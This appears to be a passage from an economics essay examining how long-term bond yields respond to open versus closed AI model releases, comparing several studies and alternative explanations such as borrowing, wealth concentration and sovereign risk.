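Björkegren may have missed this because he combined open and closed releases. If an earlier AGI forecast lowered yields by 10 basis points when the new model was closed and raised them by 10 when it was open, the average effect would be zero in a sample with equal numbers of each. When he separated the two kinds, his estimates were negative for closed releases and positive for open ones, but too imprecise for him to draw a conclusion.

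Andrews and Farboodi adopted Björkegren's correction for overlapping windows and again found that yields fall around closed releases, which is some support for that half of his result. They didn't test the other half, because when they added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, they divided the enlarged sample by AGI forecast and not by openness. The pattern remained but was less statistically significant.

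If this result is right, news that AGI is closer lowers long-term yields, at least when the news comes with the release of a closed model. In that case, someone who treated high interest rates as a sign of short timelines would wrongly take the fall in yields to mean that AGI was further away.

### Other explanations for the yields

Borrowing could explain the difference between open and closed releases. Björkegren suggests that a good open model gives many companies a reason to build their own systems and private computing clusters. If they borrow to do so, interest rates rise. A closed model mostly requires investment by its owner, and the big technology firms can pay for much of that without borrowing. If Ball is right that open weights discourage spending on data centres, that effect would push interest rates down.

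AI investment can raise interest rates even if no one believes in AGI. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reports that the data centre boom was pushing rates up, though lower housing investment was offsetting it.

Investors may also care about who gets rich. When a closed model succeeds, much of the profit goes to shareholders, who tend to be wealthy and to save a large share of what they gain. Some of those savings go into bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. An open model might spread the gains among people who spend more of them. This would explain the opposite movements, and it would mean that bond investors, like many supporters of open weights, care about concentrated wealth. But neither study measured who expected to gain.

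Another possibility is that AI makes the American government look like a safer borrower, because faster growth would bring in more tax. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, says it thinks AI may lower interest rates for some years through this effect and precautionary saving, even if it eventually raises growth. However, Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default hardly changed around the releases. In Björkegren's results, corporate bonds also moved about as much as Treasury bonds, so a change in the government's finances is unlikely to be the main cause.

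Technology companies' spending suggests more optimism about growth than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, argue that the scale of AI investment, together with the industry's own forecasts, implies that high growth is coming, though with great uncertainty. Executives who approve data centres and people who buy 30-year bonds may have different beliefs about AI.

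### Why prices can't show what investors want

Suppose that Björkegren's estimate for open releases, a rise of 6.8 basis points in real yields on 30-year bonds, is exactly right and that the standard theory explains it. With γ at 2, investors might have raised their forecast of yearly growth by 0.034 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction by 0.068 points. Higher expected growth would be a reason to welcome open weights, while a higher expected risk of extinction would be a reason to ban them. Both beliefs produce the same yield, because Chow and colleagues' argument applies equally to abundance and extinction.

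Yields also moved in response to particular models that companies had chosen to publish. We can't infer from this what would have happened if a government had forbidden the release, or whether investors would have been pleased. A price combines the views of everyone who trades, so it can't show whether the investors with short timelines are the ones who worry about open weights. A fund manager who expects AGI in 2028 and wants Congress to ban open releases can still profit by correctly predicting how bonds will move when Alibaba publishes its next model.
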